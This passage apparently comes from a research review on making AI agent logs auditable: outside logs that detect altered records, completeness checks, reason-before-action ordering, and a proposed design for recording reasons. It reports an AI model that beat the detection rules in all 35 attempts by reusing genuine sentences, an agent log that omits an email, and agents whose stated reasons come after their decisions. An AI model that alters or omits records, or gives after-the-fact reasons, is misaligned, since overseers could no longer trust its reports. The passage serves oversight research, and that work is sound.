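Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second log, kept outside the harness. One part of it recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They then compared the second log with the first and looked for anything that appeared in only one of them. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It never wrongly flagged an unaltered record as containing added or changed material.

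An AI model that studied the rules and tried to cheat succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. Counting each sentence only once blocked this method, but the stricter rule flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from another agent.

The second log is only as trustworthy as the person who runs it. As a check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched the log. Such a log can show when the model gave a reason, but the reason may still be false.

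Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented example to distinguish an unaltered log from a complete one. In the example, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. Zhao also points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't specify who should write the logs it requires. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, and it applies to the first group of these systems from 2 December 2027.

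### Recording that the reason came first

Even a complete log may not contain the agent's reason. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that records why an agent acted as well as what it did, but before each action its sample code records only the time, the session, the action's name and a label.

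Even when a system records reasons, timestamps alone may not show that a reason was written before the action. Under RFC 3161, if two timestamps are each accurate to within a second, their order is normally certain only when they are more than two seconds apart, and an agent can write a reason and run a command in less time than that.

Making the action depend on the record is safer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves a log entry before it starts the action the entry authorizes. The agent can't write to this log. After a computer crash, the log may show that the harness approved an action but not whether the action happened.

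A system for recording reasons could combine these ideas as follows:

1. The agent submits its reason together with the exact command.
2. Software that the agent can't edit saves both and sends their fingerprint to an outside service.
3. A separate program runs the command only if it matches the saved one and carries that fingerprint.
4. That program keeps its own record of the result, including the fingerprint.

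The last record couldn't exist without the first, so a reader could tell the order in which they were written without relying on anyone's clock. The harness in EPISTEME's experiment also required a reason before each shell command, but a reader of its journal has to trust that the harness recorded the order correctly. If the agent submitted several reasons before one command, the log should keep all of them so that none of the alternatives is hidden.

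Even then, the agent might have chosen the action before it submitted the reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action agents preferred at successive points in their reasoning. The agents typically committed to an action about halfway through, after changing preference six times on average. After committing, they used words related to checking 3.7 times as often. If an agent submits its reason at the end of this process, the reason probably comes after the decision, even if the log shows it before the command.
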